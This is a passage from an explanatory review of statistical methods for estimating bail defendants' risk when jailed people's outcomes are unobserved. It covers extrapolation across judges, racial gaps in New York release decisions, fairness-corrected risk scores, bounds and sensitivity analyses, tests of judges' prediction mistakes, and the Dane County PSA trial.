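The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose judge B's rate had been 19 percent instead of 20, a difference that could easily arise by chance among 700 people. A straight line would then give 25.7 percent at full release, and a curve through all three points would give 27.3 percent.

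### Average risk by race in New York City

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applies extrapolation to 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013, the period that Kleinberg and colleagues also studied. Its outcome is pretrial misconduct, defined as missing court, being arrested again before the case ends, or both. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, their 2020 working paper on the same cases, shows that about half of the released defendants with recorded misconduct had missed court, while the others had only a new arrest. The risk estimates are therefore much higher than failure-to-appear rates would be.

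Judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Among cases from the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. Some of that gap could reflect a real difference in risk, but measuring the difference requires knowing the average risk of everyone in each group, including the people who were jailed.

| How the researchers fitted the points | White defendants | Black defendants | Release gap not explained by risk |
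|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

A local linear fit gives the most weight to the judges whose release rates are closest to 100 percent. Arnold and colleagues chose it as their main estimate because it is the most flexible and leaves the smallest gap unexplained. Even so, 62 percent of the difference in release rates remains after they account for risk.

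Among the defendants judges released, 26.6 percent of white and 33.2 percent of Black defendants had a missed court date or new arrest on record. Combining these rates with the estimates for all defendants gives a rough idea of how the jailed defendants would have behaved. About 67 percent of jailed Black defendants would have missed court or had a new arrest under the local linear fit, and about 55 percent under the straight-line fit. The two fits differ by less than four points for Black defendants as a whole, but only three in ten of them were jailed, so the difference for jailed Black defendants is about 12 points.

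The next step is to compare white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. Let μ be the estimated risk for a racial group. Of the people in that group who would miss court or have a new arrest, the judge releases the share π × m ÷ μ. Of those who would do neither, the judge releases π × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − μ). The city's average rates and the local linear estimates give the following results.

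| Share released | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who would miss court or have a new arrest | 59% | 53% | 6 points |
| Of those who would do neither | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

About 39 percent of all defendants fall in the first row. Weighting the two gaps by share of defendants gives about 4.7 points, and the paper's adjustment for court and time lowers this to 4.2. The gap can come from a judge's prejudice or from a neutral-looking rule, such as heavy reliance on criminal records that reflect unequal policing, and the calculation doesn't separate the two.

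Arnold and colleagues tested the extrapolation on a quantity they already knew, each defendant's risk as predicted from recorded facts. They set aside the predictions for detained people and extrapolated from released people to everyone. The results were close to the true averages for both groups, though the true average for white defendants fell just outside the margin of error. The test is reassuring about differences in recorded facts, but it can't show whether the curve also handles differences that only the judge saw.

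The finding that risk doesn't explain the whole gap is more certain than the risk estimates. If white risk is 34.6 percent, Black risk would have to be 51.6 percent to explain all of it. The researchers also got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which matters because police may be quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct. That would inflate their measured risk and hide part of the unexplained gap.

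### An algorithm trained without race

The same method can test a risk tool. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model like Kleinberg and colleagues' on released New York defendants, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They set its cut-off to recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the same share the judges had released. The outcome was again a missed court date or a new arrest.

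The algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, so in addition to average risk, this test requires the share of each racial group whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. The researchers calculated this share among each judge's released defendants and extrapolated it to full release, as before. The estimated share was 22.6 percent for white defendants and 21.3 percent for Black defendants.

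Dividing by each group's risk shows that, among defendants who would miss court or have a new arrest, the algorithm recommended release for about 65 percent of white defendants (22.6 ÷ 34.6) and about 49 percent of Black defendants (21.3 ÷ 43.6). Among defendants who would do neither, the published figures imply a gap of only two or three points. Averaged over defendants who would and would not do these things, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About four-fifths of that gap came from recommending release more often for white defendants who would have missed court or had a new arrest.

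The judges' gap, estimated from the same cases with the same kind of fit, was 4.2 points. On this measure, the algorithm treated the two groups less equally than the judges did, although it was not given defendants' race. It was trained on criminal records and charges, which differ between the groups. A simpler model based on the facts in the Public Safety Assessment had a gap of 6.7 points. That model only approximated the actual assessment, because the researchers had no data on pending charges and used past arrests in place of past jail or prison terms.

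If the researchers had tested the algorithm only on released defendants, they would have found a gap 1.2 points smaller, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. In the invented example of two groups that judges jailed at different rates, testing only released defendants made a tool that treated the groups identically seem to treat them differently. In New York, the same shortcut would have shown the correct direction of the gap and roughly the right size.

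### Correcting the facts that go into a score

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, went from measuring the gap to removing it. The manuscript that preceded the article, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), sets out the method for scores that add up weighted facts, as most pretrial tools do. For such a score,

gap in average scores = sum, over all facts, of weight × gap in that fact,

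where each gap compares Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released.

In an invented example, 30 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants have a prior felony conviction, but all of them would behave alike if released. If a conviction adds 10 points to the predicted risk, this difference puts the average Black defendant's score 0.8 points above the average white defendant's. The correction subtracts 0.08 from the entry of every Black defendant, so for them a conviction counts as 0.92 and no conviction counts as −0.08. Both groups then have the same average entry, so the fact creates no gap between their average scores, whatever weight it gets. The researchers repeat this for every fact and then fit the score.

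Researchers cannot directly compare defendants who would behave alike if released, but the calculation needs only a few averages, such as the share of all defendants who have a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct. Researchers can estimate these averages by extrapolating across judges, then fit a score for all defendants without assigning an outcome to any jailed person.

An ordinary score trained on released defendants gave Black defendants a predicted risk 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected score removed this gap, as designed, and had a mean squared error 12.1 percent lower. (Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1.) Correcting for the missing outcomes alone cut the error by about 12.5 percent, and removing the racial gap then raised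 it slightly.

Arnold and colleagues fitted the new score to the extrapolated averages and used the same averages to measure its error, so the version corrected only for missing outcomes was bound to do at least as well as the ordinary score. The size of the improvement is meaningful only if the extrapolation is right. The ordinary score was also a weak baseline. Its error of about 0.24 is roughly what would result from giving every defendant a risk of 39 percent, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct according to the 2022 estimates.

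Most of these results combine missed court dates with new arrests. The manuscript also includes results for failure to appear alone, where the gap was 1.1 points for the ordinary score and zero for the corrected score. The 1.1-point gap is smaller than the combined one roughly in proportion, since missed court dates are about half as common as misconduct of either kind.

The fairness correction worked almost as well without extrapolation, leaving a gap of 0.2 points when the researchers built the corrected score from released defendants only. A court with one judge, or with judges who all release similar shares of defendants, might therefore still be able to reduce the gap, though New York's result may not hold elsewhere. Like the correction Mishler and colleagues proposed, the method requires each defendant's race. Arnold and colleagues warn that this could expose a court to a claim of disparate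 treatment (intentional discrimination), even as it reduces the risk of a claim about unequal effects.

A more direct way to learn from several judges is to treat the extra people a lenient judge releases as typical of all defendants. In the three-judge example, judge C released 200 more people than judge B and had 76 more absences, so 38 percent of the extra people missed court. A researcher could make the same comparison for each type of defendant and use the results to train a model. This gives the right risk only if the unrecorded facts that make people miss court don't affect which extra people the lenient judge releases. In this example they do, because judges first release the people they trust. The direct method therefore estimates the risk at 38 percent, while the line gives 26 percent.

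### Comparing judges with the tool they override

Extrapolation can also help show whether judges should depart from a tool's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had a risk report with scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They jailed 12 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

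A judge may override the tool because of a general preference for releasing more or fewer people, which doesn't indicate skill or a lack of it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores would commit misconduct if the court released them all.

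Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so the researchers extrapolated. For defendants below the chosen score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They then repeated this for other scores. Many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually doesn't have to be extended as far as it would for all defendants. Unlike contraction, this method tests whom the tool would release, including people whom lenient judges had jailed.

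Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the tool would have had at the same release rate. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 percent did better than the tool. The version they published in 2025 also reports the 90 percent figure.

The researchers count a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. In this city, the great majority of people with misconduct had only a new arrest, so the main result is mostly about arrests. They report broadly similar results when they count only failures to appear.

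They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than random release would have done. This finding is less secure because it depends on the estimated misconduct rate if all defendants were released. That estimate is surprisingly low, at 14.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent among the people whom judges actually released.

For every 100 defendants, judges released 83, of whom about 13.2 had misconduct on file. If 14.7 of all 100 would have committed misconduct if released, only 1.5 of the 17 people in jail would have, or about 9 percent. The local linear fit gives 13.5 percent for all defendants, which implies about 2 percent for the people in jail. But the tool recommended detention for about four in ten of the jailed people, compared with one in ten of those released. Among released people, those with a detention recommendation had a misconduct rate 14.8 points higher than those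 with a release recommendation. Based on the recommendations alone, about 21 percent of the jailed people would have committed misconduct if released.

Either the judges' private impressions pointed strongly in the wrong direction, as Angelova and colleagues interpret the result, or the extrapolated figure is too low. An estimate two standard errors higher, at 16.7 percent, would imply a rate of about 21 percent for the jailed group and leave far fewer judges below the random benchmark. The comparison with the tool is less sensitive to the extrapolation. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and used worst-case assumptions for the remaining people, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

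In the New York estimates, by contrast, jailed defendants are much riskier than released ones. Both sets of estimates could be right, since they cover different cities, periods, and mixes of arrests and missed dates. It would still be unwise to apply one city's estimate for jailed people to another city.

### Judges who hear different defendants

Extrapolation, like contraction, gives wrong estimates if lenient judges hear easier cases. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared judges who sat in the same courtroom and shift, on the same day of the week and in the same month. Defendants' recorded characteristics had little relationship to which judge they got, although the test for Black defendants was close to statistical significance (p = 0.10).

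The adjustment for courtroom and time assumes that a busy court or a bad month shifts every judge's release rate by the same amount. An adjusted release rate above 90 percent may belong to a judge who released fewer people than that but worked in courts with riskier defendants. Some judges near the end of the line, the part of the plot that matters most, therefore look very lenient partly because of the adjustment. When the researchers let each judge's leniency vary over time and by borough, they got similar estimates of the unexplained gap, but with margins of error so wide that they could no longer rule out a gap of zero.

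The method also assumes that judges affect defendants' behaviour only by releasing or jailing them. This assumption is more plausible in New York, where 85 percent of the released people went home with no conditions. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges attached supervision or similar conditions to about half of the releases and money bail to more than a third. If lenient judges also impose gentler conditions, the line mixes the effect of release with the effect of the conditions.

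### Judges who rank defendants differently

Many methods that compare judges assume that everyone ranks defendants in the same order and that only the cut-off differs. Extrapolation can work without this. In a simple model that Arnold and colleagues describe, each judge lines up defendants from most to least trusted and releases them in that order. Let λ be the difference in risk between the two ends of the line, so a skilled judge has a large λ. The rate among the people the judge releases is then

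m = μ + λ × (π − 1) ÷ 2.

When a judge releases every defendant, the last term is zero, so every judge's curve ends at the true average μ, regardless of the judge's skill.

The difficulty arises when judges' skill is correlated with their leniency. Suppose the true average is 26 percent and the three judges again release 50, 70 and 90 percent of defendants.

| | All three equally skilled (λ = 0.4) | Lenient judges more skilled (λ = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
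|---|---|---|
| Judge A's rate | 16% | 21% |
| Judge B's rate | 20% | 21.5% |
| Judge C's rate | 24% | 24% |
| Straight line at full release | 26% | 24.4% |
| Quadratic curve at full release | 26% | 26% |

The curve gives the right answer in the right-hand column because skill rises steadily with leniency. If skill rose in some other pattern, the curve would also be wrong, and the researcher has no record of skill to check. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges with the same release rate often had quite different misconduct rates, and misconduct did not rise with leniency. Judges there evidently differ a lot in skill, so a good fit is not enough to justify the choice of curve.

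Some kinds of defendant may face no lenient judges. In New York, judges almost always denied bail on charges such as murder, kidnapping and arson. These charges made up only about 0.8 percent of the cases, so they hardly affect the average, but an estimate for these defendants alone would be a guess.

### Jail time inside the released group

Researchers who extrapolate exclude people who stayed in jail, which removes the most obvious contamination, but they still rely on the file to identify who was released. Suppose 50 of the 900 people listed as released by judge C never left jail, and none of them has a missed date. The 216 absences then came from 850 people, so judge C's true release rate is 85 percent and the true failure-to-appear rate among those released is 25.4 percent. A straight line through the corrected points gives 28.9 percent at full release instead of 26. The 50 wrong entries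 among 3,000 cases change the estimate by almost three points because they belong to the judge whose release rate is closest to 100 percent.

The researchers removed some of these cases. Arnold and colleagues dropped 1,284 cases with bail of one dollar, which New York judges set when a defendant is already in custody on another charge. Angelova and colleagues dropped 2,144 cases in which another legal hold would have kept the person in jail whatever the judge decided. They also found misconduct on file for 1.4 percent of the people listed as detained, probably because of coding errors, and got the same results after excluding those people.

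The bias from late release, which can also distort contraction, is harder to remove. Suppose strict judges set higher bail, which keeps people in jail longer and lowers judge A's rate from 16 to 14 percent, while the other two judges' rates stay the same. The line becomes steeper, and its value at full release rises from 26 to 26.8 percent. Both research teams count a person as released if they got out at any point before the case ended, so their strictest judges' rates may be too low and their estimates for all defendants somewhat too high.

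## Bounds on risk when the missing outcomes cannot be recovered

Extrapolation gives a single failure-to-appear rate for all defendants, but that rate depends on the shape of a line beyond the most lenient judge. A researcher who doesn't want to rely on the line can instead report bounds, which are the lowest and highest rates consistent with the court's records.

### The range with no assumptions

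New York City judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed court. Out of every 1,000 defendants, then, 736 were released and about 112 of them missed court. We don't know whether the other 264 would have appeared, so the failure-to-appear rate with everyone released could be anywhere from 11.2 percent, if all 264 came to court, to 37.6 percent, if none did.

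As before, let p be the share released and q1 the failure-to-appear rate among them. Then

lowest rate = p·q1

highest rate = p·q1 + (1 − p).

The lowest possible failure-to-appear rate comes from using the court file as it stands, with no missed dates for people who were detained. The highest comes from counting every detention as a missed date. The true rate lies between them, provided the records are right about who was free and who missed court. Adding more cases does not narrow the range.

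The width of the range is 1 − p, the share of defendants in jail, so the range widens as detention rises. Judges released more than 90 percent of the New Yorkers with low predicted risk, so the range for them is less than 10 points wide. It is much wider for the riskiest 1 percent, the people judges most often consider jailing. Judges released only 48.5 percent of them, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court, so the true rate for the group could be anywhere from 27 to 79 percent.

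In the New York data that Arnold and colleagues used, the share of defendants who would miss court or have a new arrest if released could be 20 to 44 percent for white defendants and 23 to 54 percent for Black defendants, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done. The ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the records don't show which group is riskier. The risk for Black defendants could even be 51.6 percent, high enough to explain the whole gap in release rates, but only if about 94 percent of the jailed Black defendants would have missed court or been arrested again.

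The same approach works for measures of accuracy. In the invented group B, judges jailed 200 of the 400 people the tool flagged. If none of those 200 would have missed court, the tool's true positive rate is 43 percent (75 of 175), and if all of them would have, it is 73 percent (275 of 375). The true rate was 60 percent. The calculation is harder when judges also jail unflagged people, because any absences among them would add to the total but not to the number the tool caught. The true positive rate is highest if every jailed person with a flag would have missed court and every jailed person without one would have appeared. Rambachan and colleagues show how to find the highest and lowest possible values for a wide class of accuracy measures.

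### Limits from more lenient judges

If a court assigns cases at random, every judge's defendants have the same true rate, apart from chance differences, so that rate must fall within every judge's range. The three invented judges from the extrapolation example each had 1,000 defendants.

| Judge | Jailed | Rate among the released | Range for all defendants, from this judge's files | Range for this judge's jailed defendants, using judge C's files |
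|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 16% | 8% to 58% | 27% to 47% |
| B | 300 | 20% | 14% to 44% | 25% to 59% |
| C | 100 | 24% | 21.6% to 31.6% | 0% to 100% |

Judge C's files show that between 216 and 316 of any 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. Among the defendants judge B released, 140 missed court, so between 76 and 176 of the 300 judge B jailed would have done so. Even the lower figure is 25 percent of those jailed, compared with 20 percent of those released. The records therefore show, without fitting a line or curve, that judge B jailed riskier people on average than judge B released.

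A judge who releases many people who then miss court can narrow the range further. Suppose a fourth judge releases 880 of 1,000 defendants, and 250 of those released miss court. At least 25 percent of all defendants would therefore miss court if released, and the range becomes 25 to 31.6 percent.

These limits require random assignment, but unlike extrapolation they do not require a particular curve, and they hold even if judges differ in skill and rank defendants in different orders. The range stays wide where no judge is very lenient. The most lenient fifth of New York judges jailed 17.1 percent of defendants, so using them as the limit narrows the city's range only from 26.4 points to 17.1. Picking the tightest limit from many judges also tends to select judges whose numbers were unusual by chance, which makes the range too narrow. Grouping judges, as in contraction, reduces this problem.

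### Capping the difference between jailed and released defendants

A researcher can also narrow the range by assuming that jailed defendants are not too different from released defendants with the same recorded facts. This is called sensitivity analysis, because the researcher varies the assumption to see how sensitive the result is to it. In one version that Rambachan and colleagues describe, the jailed would miss court at most Γ (gamma) times as often as the released. If they would miss it exactly Γ times as often,

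true risk = q1 × [p + (1 − p) × Γ].

At Γ = 1, jailed and released defendants are equally risky, which is the exchangeability assumption. If the jailed New Yorkers were between one and two times as risky as the released ones, the city's failure-to-appear rate would be between 15.2 and 19.2 percent. This range treats all defendants as one type, but judges jail people with long records more often. Applying the cap separately to each type gives a better answer, as the invented court with 800 short-record and 200 long-record defendants shows.

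| Assumption about the jailed | Short record | Long record | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% to 19% | 10% to 85% | 9.2% to 32.2% |
| Half to twice as risky as similar released people | 9.5% to 11% | 25% to 70% | 12.6% to 22.8% |
| One to two times as risky | 10% to 11% | 40% to 70% | 16% to 22.8% |
| Equally risky | 10% | 40% | 16% |

With no assumption, the ranges for the two types of defendant overlap, so a researcher could not tell whether a long record raises the risk. Under either cap, a long record clearly raises it. Both capped ranges include 19 percent, the true rate in the version of the example where judges noticed something unrecorded. Weighting and copying outcomes both missed that rate.

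Γ cannot be estimated from the data because it depends on how people would have behaved if they had been released. Researchers therefore often report the value of Γ at which a conclusion fails. In the earlier example of two groups ranked in the wrong order, judges released 60 percent of group A, with a failure-to-appear rate of 20 percent, and all of group B, with a rate of 24 percent. Group A is safer if Γ is below 1.5 and riskier if it is above. A court can then consider whether its judges are good enough at spotting risk that the people they jail would be 1.5 times as risky as released people with the same file. Rambachan and colleagues did a similar calculation for loans at an Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants. They calculated how much unfunded applicants would have to differ from funded ones for that gap to disappear.

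Comparing judges can help a court choose a plausible cap. In the three-judge example, the people judge B jailed were between 1.3 and 2.9 times as risky as those judge B released. Kleinberg and colleagues also combined judge comparisons with a cap in their worst-case check, which multiplied the risk of people whom even lenient judges jail.

Lenders can sometimes also use a rejected applicant's record on a credit card from another lender as a substitute for the missing outcome. Rambachan and colleagues show how to turn such a substitute into bounds, if it matches the real outcome as often for rejected applicants as for accepted ones. For bail, the nearest equivalent might be a detained person's attendance in another case while free, but that case may have involved a different charge, lawyer and reminders.

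A cap also shows when hidden information would change a tool's ranking. If the tool underestimated every type of defendant by the same factor, the order would stay the same, and a court that jailed the riskiest 10 percent would jail the same people. But the factor in the formula depends on the release rate, so it differs between types. With Γ = 2, the estimate for New York's riskiest 1 percent rises by about half, while the estimates at the low end rise by less than a tenth, so the scores spread apart but keep their order. The order would reverse only if judges had jailed many people of a type that looks safe, or had much better private information about some types than others.

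### Varying a hidden trait in bail rules

Jung and colleagues used a different form of sensitivity analysis to check how much their simple bail rule, based on age and past missed court dates, would raise the failure-to-appear rate. Their first estimate was only 0.3 percentage points, but it assumed that judges used only information in the file.

To relax the assumption, the researchers supposed that some defendants have a hidden trait, such as seeming sympathetic, and that these defendants have twice the odds of release without bail. The trait could also double their odds of missing court, halve them or leave them unchanged, and its effect could differ between people released without bail and people with bail set. The share of defendants with the trait could range from 10 to 90 percent. Across all combinations, the rule's estimated failure-to-appear rate typically moved by only half a percentage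 point. When the trait could triple the odds instead, the estimate moved by about one point.

They also estimated the rule's result separately from each judge's cases. The judges released from 50 to more than 90 percent of defendants without bail, so if hidden information mattered a lot, the estimates should have differed with how often a judge's decisions matched the rule. The estimates stayed at about 12 to 14 percent, even for judges who agreed with the rule in nearly 80 percent of cases, where most of the outcomes were observed.

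A year later, *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, which Jung wrote with two of the same colleagues and Avi Feller, gave reason to doubt those narrow margins. The researchers built artificial versions of the 165,055 cases, so they knew what each defendant would do with and without bail. Then they hid most of the recorded facts, leaving only age, or age and gender, or age, gender and past missed court dates. The ranges from the 2017 method often missed the true rate. Their width also stayed about the same however much information was hidden, because the researcher chooses the strength of the unmeasured trait instead of estimating it from the data.

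The 2018 method replaces the fixed settings with a statistical model in which the hidden trait has unknown effects that vary with a defendant's predicted risk. The model discards combinations of effects that don't fit the data. Its ranges included the true rate in all three artificial datasets and were wider when more was hidden. On the real cases, the range was wider for rules that differed more from current practice. For rules that released almost everyone, the ordinary estimate fell below the whole range, as expected if judges had detained people who were riskier than their files suggested. Some rules still released more people than the judges did and had fewer absences.

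This supports simple rules more strongly than the 2017 analysis did, but the test was favourable to the model. The researchers generated the artificial outcomes with logistic regression, the same kind of equation their model uses. The hidden facts were also ordinary entries from the file, rather than things only a judge in the courtroom could notice. The ranges are narrower than the no-assumption bounds because the model adds information, and they could be too narrow if the model's form is wrong.

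### Whether private information could explain a judge's choices

When a judge jails someone with a low predicted risk and releases someone with a high one, the judge may have made a mistake or known something the prediction left out. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) uses bounds to identify some of these mistakes. The manuscript version (Rambachan 2022) describes the test and the New York results in detail.

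Suppose a judge predicts accurately from the file and from private impressions, and jails everyone whose chance of missing court is above some cut-off. Whatever the cut-off, everyone released then has a lower chance of missing court than everyone jailed, so no type of released defendant can miss court more often than any type of jailed defendant would have if released. If some released type does, no combination of cut-off and private information can explain the judge's decisions.

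In an invented example, a judge hears 100 defendants with high predicted risk and releases 50, of whom 23 miss court (46 percent). The same judge hears 100 with low predicted risk, jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. A more lenient judge releases 95 of 100 similar low-risk defendants, and 10 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, the total would be 15 in 100. So at most 7 of the 20 low-risk defendants jailed by the stricter judge would have missed court, or 35 percent. The high-risk defendants that judge released missed court more often than that, so the judge ranked these defendants wrongly. Jailing some of them and releasing the same number of the jailed low-risk defendants would have reduced absences without jailing more people.

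The test has to assume limits on both the missing outcomes and the judge's preferences. Without the first, all 20 jailed people might have been certain to miss court, and the judge might have known it. Without the second, the judge could have a separate cut-off for every type of defendant, which could explain any pattern of decisions. Rambachan therefore lets the judge's preferences depend on a few facts, such as race and age, and assumes that everything else in the file matters only for predicting who will miss court.

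He applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most New York cases between 2008 and 2013, each of whom heard at least 5,000. A model trained on other judges' released defendants sorted people into ten bands of predicted risk. He then used cases from the most lenient fifth of judges to bound the missing outcomes.

| Facts the judge's preferences may depend on | Judges failing the test | Judges failing after allowing for 25 separate tests |
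|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

Testing 25 judges would produce one or two failures by chance alone, so the last column uses a stricter standard. The lowest figure in that column gives the paper's main finding, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about who will miss court. This means five of the city's 25 busiest judges, not a fifth of all its judges. It is a minimum because the bounds are wide enough that a judge who predicts badly may still pass.

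For the judges who failed, the worst misrankings all involved the two safest or two riskiest of the ten risk bands, and most involved Black defendants. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk people as more alike than they were. They may have given the file too little attention.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain the same analysis more plainly for the University of Chicago Crime Lab and add further checks. In one, they replaced the limit from lenient judges with a cap on how much riskier jailed defendants could be than released ones. They tried caps of up to roughly ten times the risk of the released, and many judges still failed under a range of them. At least 64 percent of judges failed when the test counted new arrests as well as missed dates, and at least 20 percent failed when judges could weigh missed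 dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests separately. Among judges who failed the ordinary test with preferences based on race and age, the median judge erred in at least 31 percent of decisions.

Judges who set bail must also predict what a person can pay, so the 2022 manuscript tests the two predictions together, and at least 32 percent of the judges fail the test.

Rambachan and Ludwig stress that a failure could reflect a wrong assumption about judges' preferences. For example, a judge might be reluctant to jail a parent who is also more likely to miss court. If the file omits family circumstances, that reluctance would look like a mistake. The assumption that cases were randomly assigned may also be wrong. A check of whether lenient and strict judges heard similar defendants found no problem overall, but it found one among young Black defendants. Most of the largest misrankings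 involved Black defendants of one age group or another. This doesn't overturn the finding, but the evidence would be stronger if the check had also found no problem among young Black defendants.

### Replacing some of a judge's decisions

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges. He scored each policy by two kinds of harm, releasing people who miss court and jailing people who would have appeared, and varied their relative weight. Because of the missing outcomes, each policy has a range of possible scores, and he compared the worst score in each range.

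For judges who failed the test, a rule that made every decision did better than the judges at most weights placed on unnecessary jailing. It did worse, by as much as 25 percent, when jailing someone unnecessarily counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date. The judges seem to have had useful private information about people in the middle of the risk range, which the rule did not use. A rule that decided only the two safest and two riskiest bands, and left the rest to the judge, was never worse than the judge and was up to 20 percent better. For judges who passed the test, replacing them with the rule could lead to worse results.

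The published abstract's claim that replacing judges where they make these mistakes "dominates the status quo" is stronger than the comparison supports. A policy with a better worst-case score isn't necessarily better, because the two worst cases can rest on different assumptions about the jailed defendants. The manuscript's wording, "weakly dominates", also allows for weights at which the rule brings no gain. Rambachan and Ludwig call the replacement a thought exercise, since judges would keep the final decision, and note that the cases predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

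### Finding a fairer tool that is at least as accurate

A person challenging a risk tool might argue that another tool would make fewer mistakes and treat two groups more equally. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines whether court records can prove this. The frontier is the set of results that no tool can improve on one measure without doing worse on another. The measures are each group's error rate and the gap between the groups in how often the tool flags people.

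The missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether a tool is on the frontier, because each guess about what the jailed defendants would have done produces a different frontier. The paper fills in the missing outcomes in the existing tool's favour, assuming that every jailed person would have done exactly what the tool predicted. If another tool still performs better, the existing tool is off the frontier whatever the jailed people would have done.

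Suppose a tool flags all 100 defendants of one type as likely to miss court. Judges released 90 of them, and 70 came to court. The flags are wrong for at least those 70 people. Removing the flags would be wrong for at most 30, the 20 who missed court and the 10 in jail, so it would reduce errors whatever the 10 in jail would have done. If judges had released only 40 and 30 had come to court, the flags might be wrong for as few as 30 people and removing them might be wrong for as many as 70, so the records would not show which choice was better. In general, the records can show that flagging a type is wrong more often than right only if more than half of its members were released and came to court.

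When a tool fails the test, the paper constructs one replacement that makes fewer errors in both groups and has no larger gap between their flagging rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. This guarantee applies only to tools that give a yes-or-no flag and only to one definition of accuracy and one of fairness. Accuracy is measured by the share of defendants the tool gets wrong, counting a needless flag the same as an overlooked absence. Fairness means flagging the same share of each group, which is different from having equal true and false positive rates. Every type of defendant must include released people who came to court and released people who did not, so the method does not cover charges on which judges never grant release. Passing the test shows only that a tool would be efficient under at least one guess about the jailed defendants' missing outcomes, and that guess may be far-fetched.

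Estimating the frontier itself again requires exchangeability and positivity, whatever definition of accuracy or fairness is used. The October 2026 draft is preliminary and does not yet include results from real data.

### Claims about a tool's largest errors

A tool with a low average error can still be badly wrong for a small group, and judges may have jailed many people in that group. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) derives bounds on the average size of a predictor's worst errors, such as the worst 5 percent, which is called conditional value-at-risk in finance.

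His opening example is easy to adapt to bail. A court's defendants all look alike on paper. The court releases a quarter of them, and half of those released miss court. One tool predicts that everybody will appear and another that nobody will. Each tool's score is its error rate on the half of all cases where it does worst. If every jailed defendant would have come to court, the first tool scores 0.25 and the second scores 1. If none would have, the scores are reversed. The court's records are the same either way, so nobody can tell from them which tool is safer, even with more cases from the same judges.

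Mansouri narrows the range by capping how much the odds of missing court, rather than the risk, can differ between jailed and released defendants. If 40 percent of released long-record defendants miss court and the odds for the jailed can differ by a factor of up to two, between 25 and 57 percent of the jailed would miss court. Unlike a cap on risk, a cap on odds can't produce a rate above 100 percent. The resulting bounds on the worst errors are exact, meaning that every value inside them is possible given the records and the cap. If the top of a tool's range is below an acceptable limit, the tool meets the limit whatever its true error is, and if two tools' ranges don't overlap, the tool with the lower range is better. These conclusions depend on the cap, which must come from outside the data. Mansouri tested the method on artificial data and loans, not on bail.

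He also shows which missing outcomes would reduce the uncertainty most if found. In tests on loans whose repayment outcomes he knew but hid, recovering about 16 percent of them in the best order removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16 percent for a random selection. This works when the outcomes exist somewhere, as when a patient has gone to another hospital, but nobody can look up whether a person who spent the whole case in jail would have come to court. An audit could still help a court when a researcher has wrongly classed defendants as detained, as with many of Pennsylvania's "bond terminated" cases.

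## What trials, bail reform and retraining do to the missing outcomes

When courts change how they make release decisions, they could reveal outcomes that detention used to hide. Researchers have looked for these outcomes in a randomised trial and in records from after bail reform. Developers who retrain a risk score on recent cases also rely on new outcomes, but the old score may have influenced which ones they can see.

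### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of the PSA in real bail hearings, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the defendant's scores, a recommendation based on them and the criminal history behind them. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew which number came next.

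The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so a defendant given cash bail must deposit the full amount with the court or stay in jail.

The first results cover 1,891 people arrested during the trial's first year, whom the researchers followed for twelve months.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
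|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 132 (14%) | 130 (14%) |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 106 (11%) | 113 (12%) |
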